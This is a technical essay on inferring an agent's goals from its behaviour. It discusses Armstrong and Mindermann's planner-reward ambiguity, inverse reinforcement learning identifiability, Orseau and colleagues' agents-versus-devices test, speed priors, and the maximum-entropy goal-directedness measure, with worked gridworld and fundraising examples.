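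Combining these operations turns any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Running the original pair gives the policy π. The pair (p_π, 0) consists of the indifferent planner built from π and the zero reward. The pair (p_g, R_π) consists of the greedy planner and the reward built from π. Reversing both the planner and the reward in (p_g, R_π) gives (−p_g, −R_π).

Armstrong and Mindermann call a language *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions, nor the simple reversal of a pair, adds more than c bits to a pair's description length. Their Proposition 7 follows from this definition. When the shortest pair compatible with π is converted, each result also fits π and is at most c bits longer, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

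Counting running time as well as length, as a speed prior does, would not remove (p_π, 0), which runs about as fast as the policy itself. Counting only one half of the pair doesn't help either. If only the reward's length counts, the zero reward scores best and the system has no goal. If only the planner's length counts, the greedy planner with R_π scores very well and every deterministic system counts as a maximizer. Requiring the two halves to have similar lengths would still let an observer treat the robot as indifferent on half of the squares and as greedy for R_π on the rest, which is no more sensible.

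### How close is close?

Proposition 7 is weaker than it sounds. Every general-purpose language is c-reasonable for some c, since each conversion is a program of some fixed length, so the proposition's strength depends on the size of c. Armstrong and Mindermann leave it to intuition how low c must be.

Even when c is small, an explanation within c bits of the shortest can be almost certainly false. If the dock explanation takes 1,020 bits and the pair with R_π takes 1,080, a prior of 2^(−K) favours the dock explanation by 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) to one. Both fit the behaviour perfectly, so no later observation changes these odds.

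A reviewer raised a version of this problem in the published reviews for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018). The submitted paper used a constant that had to satisfy several inequalities at once. The reviewer pointed out that the number of pairs counted as simple grew exponentially with this constant, and asked for upper bounds. The published version has a cleaner definition but gives no number.

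Physics shows why the size of the gap matters. Laws of nature turn an initial state of the universe into a history. We can replace a good theory with an empty initial state and a single law that generates the same history by running the good theory inside it. This degenerate theory is only slightly longer than the original, but simplicity is still useful for finding laws because the original is shorter.

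The same could be true of goals. If the intended planner and reward are the shortest way to generate a policy, a simplicity prior will prefer them to every degenerate pair built from them. Proposition 7 is consistent with this. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity picks the wrong pair also requires the right pair to be considerably longer than the shortest one.

### The unproved step

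They state that claim as Conjecture 9, which is that the description length of a "reasonable" pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum. A reasonable pair is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They give three arguments for the conjecture but no proof, partly because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair.

One argument is that human biases are complicated. In an experiment on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this bias is in every situation, including why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs don't need this detail because each assigns the same regret everywhere.

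But the human policy is complicated too, since it already includes the price a person would pay after seeing any given number. The conjecture requires the reasonable pair to be long compared with the shortest program for that policy, and that program could itself include an account of anchoring.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that judgements about bias contain information that the policy lacks. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently. People disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So choosing one decomposition of a person's behaviour also reveals something about the chooser's culture and history.

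This is a better argument, but it depends on how many candidates there are. If a thousand pairs generate the policy with programs of about the same length, an observer needs about 10 bits to specify one of them. If a single pair is by far the shortest, specifying it, including all its judgements about bias, takes almost no information beyond the policy. Disagreement among people suggests that there are many candidates, but it doesn't show that they are all equally short.

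Their remaining argument is that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour and have not found one. Physics is also unfinished, but it has theories that work over a wide range. The reviewer who initially called the complexity assumption unjustified raised the paper's score after reading the rebuttal.

The conjecture seems plausible for people. We have little reason to expect a brain to consist of a reward function and a separate planner, so the shortest program for its behaviour may contain neither. The conjecture is much less plausible for a machine whose designers wrote a goal and a search procedure as separate modules. For the maze robot, the intended pair may well be the shortest program. The conjecture concerns human policies, and extending it to every system would require further argument.

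### Reversing the goal

The result about reversed goals doesn't depend on the conjecture. If (p, R) fits a policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. In a c-reasonable language, converting either pair into the other adds at most c bits, so the two have comparable description lengths (Armstrong and Mindermann's Proposition 8). Description length therefore gives little basis for deciding whether the fundraising parent wants money and chooses well or wants to avoid money and chooses terribly.

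In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Rohin Shah whether it was impossible to distinguish a perfect optimizer from an agent that does exactly the worst thing for the opposite reward. Shah agreed that this was a problem unless one adds assumptions.

Whether the reversed pair or the ordinary description contains the two extra minus signs depends on the language. If the signs take 10 bits, the prior favours the description without them by about a thousand to one. For example, a programmer can write the maze robot's code to minimize its distance from the dock without using a minus sign. The observer can describe that code as competently minimizing a cost or, with the same mathematics, as trying to maximize a reward equal to the distance and getting it wrong every time.

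A commenter called Veedrac objected that even if simplicity can't separate the two abstract pairs, it might separate a real person who competently pursues something good from one who incompetently pursues something bad. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that having a preference is an interpretation of the person, not a further physical fact. People favour the ordinary interpretation because evolution gave them machinery for empathizing with one another that makes this interpretation easy to use. An observer without that machinery would need extra bits to specify it, and might find it simpler to treat everyone as fully rational.

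That reply is convincing about behaviour but less so about mechanisms, since two machines can make identical moves by different computations. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann's own work, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. One algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if she will probably win. Another estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if she will probably lose, because she wants to flatter him. In this hand the two goals are opposites but lead to the same action, through different code. Reading her goal from the code still requires confidence that a variable labelled as her chance of winning actually represents that chance.

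### What simplicity implies for maximizers

A simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs doesn't automatically favour maximizers. The greedy planner with R_π describes a full maximizer, and the indifferent planner with the zero reward describes a system with no goal. For every deterministic policy, both pairs are within c bits of the minimum complexity. Anyone who argues that a system is a maximizer because maximization is its simplest explanation has to show that the maximizing pair is shorter, and by enough that changing the description language wouldn't reverse the result.

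The theorem isn't evidence against mild optimizers either. If engineers build a mild optimizer with a short program, that program gives a short compatible pair whose planner is the mild procedure.

The parent who picks at random from the best ten of 100 fundraising plans shows how small the differences can be. This example has to go slightly beyond Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism, since it needs planners that return randomizing policies. The observer already knows how much each plan would raise, and has at least three pairs to consider:

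- The parent wants U and samples from the best tenth. The fraction takes 3 or 4 bits.
- The parent wants min(U, 2,000), maximizes it, and breaks ties at random. The cap takes about 11 bits.
- The parent wants nothing and picks at random from a fixed list. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten plans from 100, so the list takes about 44 bits.

Each pair also needs some general instructions for sorting, maximizing or sampling, and their lengths depend on what the language already provides. In a language with a built-in command for finding a maximum, the capped goal may be shortest. A statistician's language might instead have a command for sampling from the top tenth, which would shorten the pair that uses it. These differences come to a few dozen bits at most, usually far less than the length of an interpreter.

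With a million plans, the fixed list becomes very long and the observer can confidently reject it, but the fraction and the cap remain short. Simplicity can therefore help show that the parent has a goal, while leaving open whether the parent pursues it mildly.

### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions that distinguish between pairs that give the same policy. No observation of behaviour can therefore confirm or refute them. People must share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's claim that one can't derive what ought to be from what is.

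A common normative assumption is that the agent is fully rational. This rules out every planner that doesn't maximize, including every mild one. An observer who starts from it will describe a mild optimizer as maximizing something, however much data arrives, because the observer has already assumed that the system is a maximizer.

Other assumptions use more information. One is that when people say they regret a choice, they are usually right. Under that assumption, a parent who regrets not raising more money probably didn't have a capped goal. *Normative assumptions regret* discusses this idea and grants that it helps somewhat alongside a simplicity prior. But people sometimes express regret out of politeness or by mistake, and specifying when to believe them takes a long description, which removes much of the prior's advantage.

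A useful assumption can nevertheless be much shorter than the goal it identifies. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* describes a procedure that scans an agent's source code for a component that assigns numbers to histories, a second component that uses those numbers to choose actions, and a guarantee that the agent acts by running the second on the first. If it finds all three, it returns the first component as the reward. Otherwise it returns zero. The procedure is short even if the reward function takes millions of bits. No procedure can perform this check correctly on all possible code, and this one would return zero for a human brain. But for machines with a suitable structure, it could distinguish a goal of U from a goal of min(U, 2,000), because it would find one or the other in the code.

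### Fixing the planner

Most work on inferring rewards chooses the planner in advance, which is a normative assumption. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats this choice as part of the problem's definition, because rewards can't be inferred from behaviour without specifying how rewards lead to behaviour. Even then, several rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

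A popular choice is a noisy planner that takes each move with probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the move's long-run value, including a bonus for keeping later choices random. Better moves are more likely, but no move has probability zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out what remains ambiguous if the observer knows this planner, the discount factor and the environment. Let Φ be any bounded function that gives each square a number. Replacing r(s, a) with

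r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next square, leaves behaviour unchanged. For example, the robot might receive a reward only for reaching the dock, or also receive rewards for progress along the way that balance out over time. No amount of behavioural data in the same environment separates these rewards. This ambiguity is much milder than a reversed goal, because all of them recommend the same moves.

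According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), a noisy planner can also account for any policy that gives every move a nonzero probability. The reward can be r(s, a) = ln π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives each move. Suppose the robot goes right or down with probability 0.45 each and up or left with probability 0.05 each. The rewards are then about −0.80 and −3.00, and the noisy planner turns them back into the original probabilities. The long-run value of every square is zero, so the future doesn't affect the choice.

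So a good fit is no more evidence for noisy optimization than for maximization, because the reward ln π makes a noisy planner fit the policy π, just as R_π makes a maximizer fit it.

Economists can describe even a randomizing agent as a full maximizer. As Rawat and Rust explain, models of *dynamic discrete choice* assume that the agent sees something the observer doesn't. The parent might choose a raffle one year because a friend has offered a prize. To an observer who doesn't know about the offer, the choice looks random. If these hidden influences follow the extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same form as the noisy planner's. The observer then can't tell from choice frequencies alone whether the parent is noisy or maximizes with private information.

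An observer who assumes the wrong planner can infer the wrong goal. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2022 result by Skalse and Abate that an observer who assumes noisy rationality can reliably work out which policies are optimal only if the agent takes the best actions most often. A quantilizer may not do so. If its base distribution gives bake sales far more weight than sponsored expeditions, it will usually hold a bake sale even when an expedition would raise more, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it values bake sales most.

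*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows exactly which errors in the assumed planner several common models can tolerate. It also concludes that eliminating both ambiguity and error is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### Learning the planner

Some recent work assumes the general form of the planner and estimates a few unknown features of it from behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) assumes that people maximize expected utility within cognitive limits, and infers those limits. Its test case is a T-shaped maze in which the agent's memory decays. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) uses simulated behaviour in real driving scenarios to infer what a decision-maker fails to attend to. An observer could estimate a quantilizer's fraction q in the same way, but would first have to include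 quantilizers among the possible planners.

Schwarzer and colleagues start from Armstrong and Mindermann's result and add a different kind of data. A planner is a function from rewards to behaviour, but watching one agent with one goal shows only one of its outputs. They therefore train a neural network on many examples of behaviour whose rewards are known. The network learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. They prove that its inferences are as good as the behaviour allows, provided there is enough data and the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples. In simulated robot tasks, the network inferred rewards well even from demonstrations that were arbitrarily bad at achieving them.

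The known rewards add information that the behaviour alone lacks. The network can learn from them to separate mild optimizers from maximizers of capped goals if the training examples include both and the two behave differently somewhere. If they behave identically, the network can only average their rewards. Suppose half of the parents in the training data want U, half want min(U, 2,000), and all of them choose the same plans. A network trained to minimize squared error should then predict that a new parent with the same record would value a £9,000 result at £5,500, which is wrong for every parent in the data.

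## Agents versus devices: a Bayesian comparison

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward function for any behaviour, so an observer who uses it must already assume that the system has a goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to test that assumption. An *agent hypothesis* explains behaviour by a goal that the system optimizes. A *device hypothesis* explains it by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour is under each kind of hypothesis.

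The distinction is between ways of describing a system, so a system that does no planning can still be classified as an agent. One of their examples is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network maps a board position directly to a move and plays well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device requires a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the goal of winning at Go is simple to express.

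### Two mixtures

The observer doesn't know in advance which device or which goal to consider, so each side of the comparison is a *mixture*, a weighted average over many hypotheses. If x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of outputs, the device mixture is

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x).

Here d(y|x) is the probability that device d responds to x with y, and w_d is the weight the observer gives to d beforehand. The agent mixture has the same form, with a sum over utility functions u:

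M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x).

π_u is the policy of an approximately rational agent whose goal is u. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of 1/2, so Bayes' rule reduces to

P(agent|x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Averaging stops either the agent model or the device model from winning just because it is flexible, for the same reason that the equally weighted R_π hypotheses predicted the cleaning robot's moves no better than chance.

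To calculate π_u, the observer needs a planner. Orseau and colleagues choose the *ε-greedy* planner. With probability 1 − ε, it takes one of the best moves for u, choosing uniformly at random if several tie. Otherwise, it picks uniformly at random among the remaining moves. The best moves are those with the highest long-run value given what the agent knows about its environment. In the general framework, this knowledge may be imperfect and may improve as the agent learns.

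### The cost of a mistake

The observer doesn't know ε either. Suppose the system makes T moves, of which T₊ are best moves for u and T₋ are not. Let A be the number of available moves, and b_k the number that tie for best at step k. For a given ε, the behaviour has probability

∏ (1 − ε)/b_k × ∏ ε/(A − b_k),

where the first product covers the steps with a best move and the second covers the others. Only the factor (1 − ε)^T₊ ε^T₋ depends on ε. If every value of ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, its average is a standard integral, the Beta function:

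∫₀¹ (1 − ε)^T₊ ε^T₋ dε = T₊! T₋! / (T + 1)! = 1 / [(T + 1) C(T, T₊)].

C(T, T₊) is the number of ways to choose T₊ steps out of T. Putting the other factors back gives Orseau and colleagues' equation 3:

π_u(y|x) = ∏ 1/b_k × ∏ 1/(A − b_k) × 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, T₊).

Each factor is the probability that somebody who knows the goal makes one correct guess when trying to reconstruct the moves. The factor 1/(T + 1) is the probability of guessing how many moves were best, since every number from 0 to T is equally likely. The factor 1/C(T, T₊) is the probability of then guessing which steps had those moves. For each of those steps, 1/b_k is the probability of guessing which of the moves tied for best the system took. For every other step, 1/(A − b_k) is the probability of guessing which wrong move it took.

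The cleaning robot that reached its dock by moving right, right, down and down made four best moves, two of them from squares where two moves tied. The formula gives this route a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20, compared with 1/256 for blind chance. Noisy homing with the error rate ε fixed at 0.1 gave 0.164, so not knowing ε lowers the probability by a factor of about 3. If the robot had first stepped right, gone back left and then followed the same route, it would have made six moves, one of them wrong. The formula gives that route 1/672, compared with 1/4,096 for chance. The goal still explains the moves better than chance does, but by about 6 to 1 instead of 13 to 1.

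Because every ε gets equal weight, the agent mixture includes some systems that work against their supposed goals. With one best move out of four, an agent with ε = 0.75 moves at random, and one with a higher ε chooses the best move less often than chance. If a robot made 20 moves in a row that were all wrong for reaching the dock, the formula would still favour the dock goal over random movement by about 15 to 1.

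### Trajectories on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a grid with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. They moved a triangle by hand and asked whether each path looked like an agent's or a device's. The goal class contained four equally weighted goals, each with a reward of 1 for reaching one of the balloons.

Their devices see much less. A device's next move depends only on its last move and on what lies in front of it in that direction (a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons). This makes 24 possible contexts and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic devices. The mixture also includes devices that respond at random with fixed probabilities. In practice, if a context has come up n times and move i followed n_i times, the mixture gives i a probability of (n_i + 1)/(n + 4) the next time that context comes up.

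The table gives negative log-likelihoods in nats, so the lower number marks the better explanation. The odds follow from the differences.

| Path | Device | Agent | Favoured explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, 300 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 900 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 suffice | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, 100,000 to 1 |
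| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device, 100 billion to 1 |
| Changing goals midway, with a switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, 700 trillion to 1 |
| The same path without the switching prior | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device, a trillion to 1 |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 12 to 1 |

A rough calculation reproduces the circling result. Suppose the triangle goes round a block of four empty squares. It meets four contexts about six times each and always makes the same move in each. The probabilities of its moves in one context are 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and so on, which multiply to 1/84 after six visits. Over 25 steps this comes to about 18.1 nats. Goals predict the path badly because only about half of the moves approach any given balloon. The agent mixture scores 37.48 nats, which is worse than the 25 ln 4, or 34.66, for uniformly random moves.

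The evidence favors the device even more strongly for wall-following. The paper reports a relative loss of 17.24 nats for the agent, although its own likelihoods differ by 25.46. Even the smaller number means odds of about 30 million to 1. Orseau and colleagues remark that saying the system wants to avoid walls seems less apt once one has the rule "turn right at a wall". Their calculation doesn't test that goal, though, because the goal class contains only balloons. Wall avoidance would probably have done badly too, since it makes nearly every move in open space equally good and so does little to predict the next one.

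The random path shows a limitation of comparing only two hypotheses. The posterior probability of a device is 0.92, even though a four-sided die would score 138.63 nats, better than either mixture. The posterior only compares the two hypotheses with each other, so an observer has to look at the likelihoods to see that neither fits the path well.

The equal prior also matters when the evidence is modest. Someone who thought devices were a thousand times as common as agents would be roughly undecided after seeing the triangle go straight to the magenta balloon. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds, where an observer can list every goal and compute the best moves for each.

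### Changing one's mind

In one of the paths, the triangle sets off towards one balloon, then turns round and heads for the green one. Under any single goal, a large part of this path is a mistake. Orseau and colleagues therefore use a *switching prior*, which lets the agent change goals. After step t, the agent keeps its current goal with probability t/(t + 1), and otherwise draws a goal afresh. A switch after 50 steps lowers the log-probability by about ln 51 + ln 4, or 5.3 nats. If the path needs no switch, allowing for switches lowers the log-probability by at most ln(t + 1).

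The switching prior doesn't combine well with the integral over ε, so for this path they replace the integral with an average over 50 evenly spaced values of ε. The observer can also track the probability of each goal along the path. Early on, the observer can rule out the magenta balloon but not the other goals. After the triangle turns round, the observer becomes certain that its goal is the green balloon only once the triangle has entered the middle corridor.

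With the switching prior, the agent's negative log-likelihood falls from 92.14 to 30.30, and the verdict changes from "device" to "agent". The observer is considering a different class of goals, but the triangle's behaviour is the same. A verdict of "device" therefore means that none of the goals the observer considered explains the behaviour well, though a richer set might.

### Why the slow route still looks like an agent's

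The triangle that takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon wastes 30 of them, but the odds still favour an agent over a device by about 100,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the balloon is hard to reach, which outweighs the detours.

Equation 3 evaluates each move from the square where the triangle then stands, so after a wrong turn, the move that undoes it counts as a best move. If all 30 wasted moves were detours and their reversals, 15 moves would be wrong and 51 right. If they were all bumps into walls, 30 would be wrong and 36 right. Either way, most of the moves are the best available, and together they lead through a long, winding passage. A device whose input extends only one square ahead can't predict them nearly as well as an agent can. Chance would score 91.5 nats on this path, so the device mixture improves on chance by 8 nats and the agent mixture by 19.5.

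The wrong moves enter the calculation only as noise. With a uniform prior on ε, the posterior mean is (T₋ + 1)/(T + 2), which lies between 0.24 and 0.46 for this path. The observer concludes that the triangle wants the shortest route to the blue balloon but fails to take it on many of its moves. The triangle might instead have been in no hurry, but the agent mixture includes no planner that goes slowly by design, so the observer can only interpret such a system as a maximizer that makes mistakes.

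The posterior also doesn't measure how hard a system optimizes. The slow route gives stronger evidence of agency than the straight run to the magenta balloon, even though the straight run is flawless. The two paths have different targets and lengths, so this isn't a fair comparison, but it shows that the posterior grows with the number of moves that the goal predicts better than the device mixture does. The parameter ε comes closest to measuring effort, but the observer averages over it before comparing agents with devices.

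### How people explain detours

The idea of switching goals comes from psychology. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied how people infer a moving object's goal. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked destinations. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal.

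Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with several Bayesian models. Each assumes the familiar noisy planner but multiplies Q by a factor β, so the dot rarely leaves the best route when β is high. One model gives the dot a single fixed goal, another lets the goal change, and a third allows a subgoal along the way. The researchers also tested a rule of thumb based only on the latest move.

The ratings correlated at 0.82 with the fixed-goal model, 0.97 with changing goals, 0.93 with subgoals and 0.96 with the rule of thumb. The rule of thumb did nearly as well as the best model because most paths led clearly toward one destination. The rule of thumb failed where earlier moves mattered. In some mazes, a wall had a gap on the shortest route to destination B. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, viewers thought B less likely, even when the dot's latest moves fit A and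 B equally well.

The noise settings are more informative for the slow triangle. The fixed-goal model matched people best with β = 0.5, the changing-goal model with β = 2, and the subgoal model with β = 2.5. An observer who allows only one fixed goal has to attribute every detour to noise, and so judges the dot much less competent than an observer who allows more kinds of goals. Estimates of noise, including ε, therefore depend on what the observer has left out.

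Another of their experiments shows how to separate some purposes from noise. Viewers saw the dot reach the same destination from several starting points, then predicted its route from a new one. When all of the routes detoured through the same out-of-the-way square, viewers came to expect the next one to do so too. Random slips would not keep leading to the same place. The subgoal model's predictions correlated with the viewers' at 0.96, and the fixed-goal model's at −0.03. If the slow triangle took the same detour from many starting points, an observer could likewise conclude that the detour was not noise.

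The instructions in these experiments described the dot as an intelligent alien, so viewers didn't have to decide whether it was an agent. But Baker and colleagues sketched a two-level model of that decision. The upper level would classify motion as intentional, merely animate or inanimate, and the lower level would select a specific explanation, such as a particular goal. Orseau and colleagues later made a similar comparison with an artificial observer. They acknowledge that it remains to be tested whether the observer's posterior matches human judgements.

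### Goals without devices

Another Bayesian treatment does without device hypotheses. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, wanted to define what it would mean to satisfy the preferences of everything in a world, without a list of which things have preferences. His worlds are cellular automata, grids of cells like the Game of Life, and his candidates for having preferences are *structures*, meaning any pattern on a finite set of cells. For a structure s that exists at a given time, Bayes' theorem gives

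P(u|s) = P(s|u) P(u) / P(s).

P(u) is a simplicity prior over utility functions. P(s|u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have picked the structure s. Oesterheld treats "s has the goal u" as equivalent to "somebody who wanted u chose s" because he doesn't think there is a hidden fact about the structure's true goal.

If many other structures would serve u just as well, P(s|u) is small, because the chooser could have picked any of them. For example, most things increase entropy, so increasing entropy is hardly evidence of wanting to increase it. Ties have the same effect in equation 3, through the factor 1/b_k.

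A structure with no goals should get a high probability for a constant utility function, which makes every outcome equally good. This serves as a chance hypothesis, which Orseau and colleagues' comparison lacks. But it is a weak alternative to goal-based explanations, because a wall-follower is highly predictable without needing a goal, and with no device hypothesis, that regularity has to be attributed to some utility function. Oesterheld also leaves P(s|u) unspecified, partly because philosophers disagree about what rational choice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) contrasts this with the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who commit to a particular model of behaviour and can therefore calculate a result.

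### Devices that contain agents

The gridworld devices are too simple to plan a route. Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, in which the device mixture contains every computable device, weighted by a simplicity prior called the *Solomonoff prior*. This mixture learns any computable pattern quickly, because its total loss exceeds that of the best device by at most the length of that device's program in bits.

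But some of these devices are agents in all but name. Let an interpreter of c bits take any utility function and compute the agent's moves. Attaching it to a utility function of ℓ(u) bits gives a device program of c + ℓ(u) bits that behaves exactly as the agent does. If the agent mixture also uses a simplicity prior, the device mixture therefore contains a copy of it with every weight reduced by a factor of 2^c:

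M_d ≥ 2^(−c) M_g.

The odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. This follows from the invariance theorem, where the constant c is the length of the interpreter in bits.

The bound barely limits the odds if c is large. For the robot in the million-square maze, the device hypothesis has to include the 1,000-bit route-search program, while the agent hypothesis does not, because the search is part of the definition of π_u. The agent hypothesis could then lead by nearly 1,000 bits, but entirely because the planner's length is counted for one hypothesis and not the other. In a programming language with a built-in planning command, c might be 3 bits, and then no behaviour could raise the odds above 8 to 1.

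The conversion also works in reverse. R_π turns any deterministic device into an agent, which adds perhaps 60 bits for the extra instructions and log₂(T + 1) bits for not knowing ε. McGregor and colleagues present their result about deterministic policies as a challenge of this kind to the Bayesian approach. The problem doesn't arise with four balloons, because the goal class excludes almost every contrived goal. If the class includes all computable goals, the verdict depends on the difference between two constants that the observer fixed by choosing a language.

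### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the Solomonoff prior on devices with a *speed prior*, which also penalizes programs that take a long time to run. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the original in 2002. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduced a variant that is easier to read. It gives a sequence x the weight

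S(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|) / t(p, x),

summed over the programs p that output x, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t(p, x) its running time. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. Unlike the Solomonoff prior, a speed prior is computable, though the known methods are far too slow to use. It still predicts well: on a deterministic sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, the number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length of the sequence.

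A device that contains an interpreter now incurs a penalty for planning. An exhaustive search 30 moves ahead, with four choices at each move, examines 4³⁰ = 2⁶⁰ sequences, which adds 60 bits to the penalty. Each further move adds two more. The agent hypothesis still incurs no penalty for planning, so its advantage is no longer limited to the length of the interpreter.

Orseau and colleagues recognize that if any device can be represented as an agent, and devices carry an extra penalty, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest giving a utility function the weight 2^(−2ℓ(u)) instead of 2^(−ℓ(u)), which counts each bit of the goal's description twice. They offer this as an example of a correction and don't derive it.

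Whether counting the goal's bits twice is a good correction depends on the speed prior. It does what Orseau and colleagues want with Schmidhuber's original, which Filan and colleagues prove is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x). That prior already counts the length of every program twice, so a device of 2,000 bits gets a penalty of 4,000 bits plus the logarithm of its running time. If the same device were described as an agent that wants to do what the device does, its penalty under the ordinary weight would be only about 2,060 bits, and the observer would wrongly call it an agent. Counting the goal's bits twice raises the agent's penalty to about 4,120 bits, so the device description has the smaller penalty unless the device runs for more than about 2¹²⁰ steps.

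It creates a new problem in Filan and colleagues' variant, which counts the device's length once and the goal's length twice. Suppose a real planner has an interpreter of 1,000 bits and a search that adds 60. Its total is 1,060 + ℓ(u) bits as a device and 2ℓ(u) as an agent, so the agent hypothesis loses whenever the goal takes more than 1,060 bits to describe. A robot that seeks one square would count as an agent, but one that pursues something as intricate as a fair divorce settlement might count as a device, however well it plans.

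The doubled penalty also changes the comparison between goals. The 11 bits that specify the cap in min(U, 2,000) ordinarily reduce that goal's weight relative to U by a factor of about 2,000, but by a factor of about 4 million when they are counted twice.

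## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Orseau and colleagues' comparison depends on how many bits the observer assigns to goals, planners and devices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt, NeurIPS 2024) avoids this dependence by comparing a goal only with chance. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer can predict a system by supposing that it optimizes a given utility function. MEG follows Dennett's view that we may attribute goals where doing so helps us predict, and it measures that help in nats.

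### The most random way to do as well

To predict behavior from a utility function, an observer also needs a planner. Orseau and colleagues chose an ε-greedy planner, while MacDermott and colleagues derive theirs from the *principle of maximum entropy*, which Edwin Jaynes set out in 1957. According to this principle, someone who knows only a few facts about a probability distribution should pick the most random distribution that fits those facts, because any other choice adds an assumption.

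Here the only supposed fact is the expected utility that the system reaches. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, the observer finds the most random policy that attains it. These model policies form a family that runs from the worst possible performance to the best, with blind chance somewhere in between. The observer then picks the member m of the family that best predicts the system's policy π, and subtracts the score of chance. This is Definition 3.2 of the paper:

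MEG_U(π) = max_m E_π[ Σ_D ( ln m(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/|D|) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. Pa_D is what the system observes before making decision D, |D| is the number of options it has there, and E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows π.

In the paper's running example, a mouse starts in the middle of a grid with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. It can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The most random policy with an expected utility of 0.6 also moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-likelihood is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, and a uniformly random policy's is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores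 0.69.

These are amounts of evidence per trial. On average, an observer would need about 24 trials with the first mouse, or seven with the second, before the odds of cheese-seeking over chance rose a hundredfold.

A mouse that always turns right, wherever the cheese is, is perfectly predictable, and a device hypothesis would fit it well. But its MEG for the goal of finding cheese is zero, because predictability raises MEG only if it follows from the goal. The mouse finds the cheese only half the time, and the most random policy with that success rate is to toss a coin.

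### One dial for competence

For a single decision, every model policy has the same form as the noisy planner that inverse reinforcement learning often assumes. In situation s, it picks option d with probability

π_β(d|s) = exp(β E[U|d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β E[U|d′, s]).

β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the policy is blind chance, and as β grows it settles on the best option. For the first mouse, β is ln 2. The weights for moving towards and away from the cheese are then 2 and 1/2, a ratio of four to one.

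When a system makes several decisions, a *soft Q-value* takes the place of E[U|d, s]. The observer computes it backwards from the last decision:

Q_t(s, d) = E[ U_t + (1/β) ln Σ_d′ exp(β Q_{t+1}(s′, d′)) ],

where s′ is the next state. The logarithm is a softened maximum, which takes account of how many good options come next as well as how good the best one is.

Suppose the cleaning robot starts in square 1, makes four moves, and has the goal of ending on the dock in square 9. At very high β, the model policy takes each of the six shortest routes equally often. In square 2, for instance, it moves down with probability 2/3, because two of the three remaining shortest routes begin that way. The homing robot always takes the same one of the six routes, so its score is 4 ln 4 − ln 6 = 3.75 nats, out of a possible 5.55. The score is below the maximum because the goal doesn't predict which shortest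 route the robot takes, even though its first move to the right is as reliable as its arrival at the dock.

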